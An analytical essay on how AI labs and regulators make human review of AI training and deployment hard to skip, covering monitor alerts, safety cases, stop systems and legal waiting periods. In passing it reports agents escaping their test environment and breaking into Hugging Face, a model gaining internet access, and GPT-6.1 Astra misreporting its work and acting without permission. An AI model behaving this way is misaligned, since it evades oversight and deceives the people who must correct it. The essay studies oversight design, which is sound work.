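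In late September, OpenAI published training guidelines that cover unanswered alerts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a priority alert that contacts someone on call and can automatically pause the affected run. The pause happens if nobody acknowledges the alert within a set time, according to 卜 in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

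The September rule has most of what a forcing function needs. The acknowledgement serves as the record, a missing acknowledgement triggers a pause, and managers will quickly notice an idle training run because it is expensive. But an engineer can prevent the pause with one click, which doesn't show that anybody investigated the alert. If only one priority alert in 50 is real, an engineer who acknowledges all of them and goes back to sleep will be right 49 times out of 50. OpenAI could close this gap by combining its two rules, so that the run also pauses automatically after 30 minutes unless somebody has recorded why the alert is false.

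The little available evidence suggests that people do respond to alerts. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training gained limited internet access in September, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That is a good response, but it is a single case and didn't test what happens when nobody responds.

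OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in through the new monitor. In the replay, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Because OpenAI already knew what had happened, the replay probably overstates the monitor's performance somewhat. Still, with that much warning, even a slow human response would have come in time.

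Both rules cover only the activity that the monitor flags. If the detectors miss something, no alert goes out, so nothing pauses. People could also stop reading unflagged transcripts without causing a pause. The guidelines do call for people to check training data by hand, but neither news report mentions a pause if they don't. OpenAI could add a small random sample of unflagged transcripts to the on-call engineer's duties and pause the run if the sample went unread for a day. This would cost little compared with the monitoring itself, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

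### Safety cases and vetoes

A safety case, used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

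Under the guidelines, as 卜 reports them, the documentation covers how the team trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Someone else on the team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

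A run that needs three leaders' signatures has to wait if one of them is away. If the leaders only have a veto, the run goes ahead unless one of them objects, so an unread safety case would pass. The guidelines require leaders to review the case, which suggests that OpenAI wants signatures as well as the right to object. Enforcing this in software also matters, because a leader who is merely supposed to have read the case can put it off until after the run has started.

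Having several leaders review the same document helps less when they can rely on each other to catch flaws. If three leaders each independently had a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). But each knows that the other two are reading the document. If two of them skim it and rely on the third, the chance falls towards 50%, while the record still shows three approvals.

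The dissent may therefore be the most useful part of the procedure. It is difficult to write a specific objection to a document without reading it, and an outsider can check afterwards whether the objection made sense. If a dissent would fit any training run, its author probably didn't examine this one. OpenAI could also occasionally run a practice case with a known flaw to see whether the dissent's author or the leaders catch it.

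The guidelines make one senior leader directly responsible for each safety case and include this responsibility in performance reviews. This gives the leader a personal reason to care, but mostly about runs that go wrong. If no accidents happen, a leader who approves safety cases without reading them will look as responsible as one who reads them all.

Approvals can also go out of date. Training changes the model every day, so a case that was sound at the start of a run may no longer be sound three weeks later. 卜 reports that OpenAI wants a plan for immediately pausing all the affected runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate a case. That plan depends on somebody discovering the problem. An approval that lapsed every two weeks unless the leaders renewed it would work even if nobody was looking for problems.

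The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by OpenAI's staff or customers. The guidelines therefore don't apply to the agents that write OpenAI's own code.

### A central stop system

OpenAI has built software that can enforce the requirement for a safety case. According to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research job has its own identity in a central system, and a model must get that system's permission before producing output for the job. The system refuses if somebody has stopped the job. Any job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case.

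Either a person or the model that monitors each frontier training run can order a stop, and output ends within 35 seconds of the decision. If the central system fails, it blocks every request until it works again. OpenAI applied this to frontier research first and planned to extend it to its other research within days.

This is a true release gate, and it fails closed. If an approval is missing, the system blocks the work automatically, so nobody has to notice the missing approval. A job that produces nothing is also hard to overlook. OpenAI continually checks whether any model is running outside the system, which is sensible because researchers in a hurry will look for a way around it.

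However, the gate forces people to review a job's plan, not its output. The company in the running example could approve a good plan for its coding agents on the first day and still have 1,200 unread changes after 30 days. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to make the permission depend on continued review, for example by withdrawing it when too many flagged transcripts were awaiting human review. This would probably take little extra engineering, since the central system already decides whether each job may continue.

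### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in the life of a model. Researchers train and test it in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and then people outside the company get access. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model advances.

A model can do harm inside a company long before its public release, so a review before staff use is valuable. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that staff using a new long-running model had seen failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on those failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

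That case also shows a limit of stage reviews, because the failures appeared in use, after a review would have taken place. As OpenAI describes it, the rule doesn't require anyone to keep checking a model's work once the model has reached the staff. Skipping a stage review delays the next model but doesn't slow existing ones.

It is also unclear how senior the reviewers must be. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, and may be overseen by a committee of its board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 rules for dangerous capabilities, the group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board committee provides oversight. Leadership can therefore release a model against the group's advice, but it can't claim that the group never reviewed the decision.

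OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released externally, and to internal use only in some cases, which concern the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

### What stopped work in 2026

Safety requirements did hold up work at OpenAI in 2026, several times and at considerable cost. In each case the company has explained, a discovery set off the stop:

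| When | What stopped | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| July | Staff access to a long-running model | Staff saw new kinds of failure |
| July | Research jobs in which models could run code or use online tools | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | The break-in, and signs that a model called Astra had dangerous hacking abilities |
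| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment |

None of these stops happened because a person had failed to carry out a review. Missing reviews may still delay work at OpenAI. If a run started two days late because its safety case was two days late, the company would have no reason to announce it and no newspaper would report it, so the public record will always contain more alarms than delays of this kind.

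Some of the August measures come closer to a forcing function. On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company slowed the model's development and paused internal work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. It treated the lack of proof that Astra was safe as a reason to stop, even without proof that the model was dangerous. A good release gate likewise treats a missing test result as a failure.

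OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned. Many other jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) notes that meeting the new standards brought significant costs and delays. As with a forcing function, the work stayed on hold until somebody had done what was required, whether or not anyone found new faults. But people chose to impose these conditions after a scare, and a less worried management could have decided against them.

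The restriction on Astra ended only when OpenAI had done more tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model meets the threshold, the first the company has placed at that level, so the caution in August was justified. It also says that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

The September pause shows another benefit of stopping. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI used the time to attack its own research systems and found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and mistakes in how it had set the systems up. OpenAI resumed with frontier training cut off from the live internet. The flaws had existed while everything was running normally, but nobody had a pressing reason to look for them then.

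OpenAI has said that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models in the September pause. The company had planned to release it in October, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). Tests found that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

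This is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at a leading company, but weaker evidence of what would happen under real commercial pressure. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier, so OpenAI still had a current product. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. The company can also reuse the underlying model for further training. A harder case would be a model that customers badly wanted and that failed only one test.

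### Anthropic's reviewers

Anthropic relies heavily on automated review of code changes and, in auto mode, of an agent's individual actions. Like other automated checks, neither shows whether the company's engineers are still reading anything.

The bottleneck in human review that Anthropic reports is a forcing function only if work can't bypass review. A company can ease the bottleneck by hiring reviewers, making review faster or requiring less of it, and the last option is the cheapest.

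In the five months to August 2026, the share of Anthropic's internal AI research and development that its AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. PYMNTS attributes the figures to a paper by 22 scientists and other experts, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Nobody was following the individual steps in that 26% of the work, so the check on the result matters more. A person could still review the work by setting the goal and reading the final result carefully, and might catch many problems that way. A gate on finished work would therefore help more here than additional permission prompts.

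In early 2026, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an internal review of the alignment of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before making it widely available to employees. According to the model's system card, which reports Anthropic's safety tests, this was the first time the company had done so. The review came at the right point, before the model could touch internal systems. But a fixed period can end before the review is finished. To make the review compulsory, a developer needs a rule that holds the model back until somebody has finished, even if that takes a week.

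Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company says the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. That statement doesn't establish whether the company was waiting for a review or had simply decided to slow down, so the delay is evidence only that Anthropic can postpone expensive work.

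### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give people time to study the stronger model before it speeds up research on its successor.

A waiting period gives people time to review a model but doesn't oblige them to use it. If the wait is 60 days and nobody starts a review, the developer may still use the model on day 60. GitHub's wait timer has the same weakness.

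A small change to the rule would fix this. Let W be the waiting period and R the day on which reviewers complete their work. Under a plain waiting period, the model becomes available on day W. Under a combined rule, it becomes available on whichever day comes later:

Start = max(W, R)

With a wait of 60 days and a review that ends on day 40, both rules allow use from day 60. If the review takes until day 75, the combined rule adds 15 days. If nobody reviews the model, the combined rule never allows use. The waiting period in that rule has a separate purpose, to stop a developer from rushing a review through in a weekend.

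Amodei proposes the wait alongside compulsory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. The package would work as a forcing function if the law kept the wait in place until an assessment was finished. The power to block training would not be enough by itself, because training would go ahead unless officials used it, and an understaffed agency might never read the assessment.

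OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later, according to InfoCom. The proposal would set capability limits and require a developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models exceed each one. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests requiring developers to show that people can still monitor what the models do. Moving past a limit depends on evidence rather than a set date, so a developer that did nothing would stay below it indefinitely.

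It is hard to measure when a model reaches the limit. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published the figures for its own models, but they come from internal code and nobody outside can check them, so the developer would in effect be measuring its own compliance. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

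### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's published rules use test results to trigger review. Under the central provision, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), one or more of the company's safety councils must review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. In September 2025, DeepMind said it would also review the safety case for large-scale internal use of models that had become very capable at AI research. It had previously done such reviews only before external launches.

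A council that must approve a plan is a stronger check than one that may only object to it. But approval is required only once a test shows that the model has reached the threshold. If the company tested the model late, or used tests that were too easy, the alert would not go off and the council would not meet. A rule that withdrew staff access when the latest test was more than a month old would address late testing.

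Microsoft has concentrated on how the models themselves should behave. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the code, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule.

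That last requirement would help any release gate, because the agents behind the gate are often best placed to bypass it. An agent that followed the code would leave its work waiting for review and report that it hadn't finished. Accepting shutdown is less relevant to skipped review, because someone must first decide to shut the model down. At publication, Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

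### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of malfunction, disregard or reverse its output, interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. A separate article requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to competent people.

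These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but for most systems it doesn't require any response to skipped review, such as slowing down or stopping. A hiring system with a good stop button and a trained supervisor who never checks its output could meet the design requirement, although its user might be breaking the separate duty to oversee it.

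The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act also requires the system's logs to identify those people, so the law mandates both a release gate and a record of its reviewers. These requirements don't show whether the two people examined the match or just clicked, and lawmakers can waive the double check for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

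This article of the Act would not have required any of OpenAI's pauses. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market, and a coding agent used inside an AI company is not normally high-risk under the Act's definition.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see only the dramatic stops, which the companies announce, and a few figures the companies have chosen to release. They know that a person took three minutes to acknowledge one alert at OpenAI, but not how many alerts there were that month, how many were acknowledged in time, or how often the automatic pause has taken effect. OpenAI also hasn't said how many safety cases its leaders have vetoed, a figure that would help show whether the veto is more than a formality.

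Measures that would reveal skipped review are even rarer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish its review coverage, the size of its backlog of unread work or the age of the oldest item in it. Anthropic has released catch rates for hired testers and for its automated code reviewer, but not for its own engineers. OpenAI promises in its guidelines to publish an account of each serious misalignment incident once the investigation is over, as 卜 reports. Those accounts will reveal only the lapses in review that led to such an incident.

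On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on what each assessment needs, the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

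Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Neither question covers whether staff respond to the monitors' alerts, though the same records could help answer that.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that nobody had read the flagged transcripts for a month, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain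 how that limited its conclusions.
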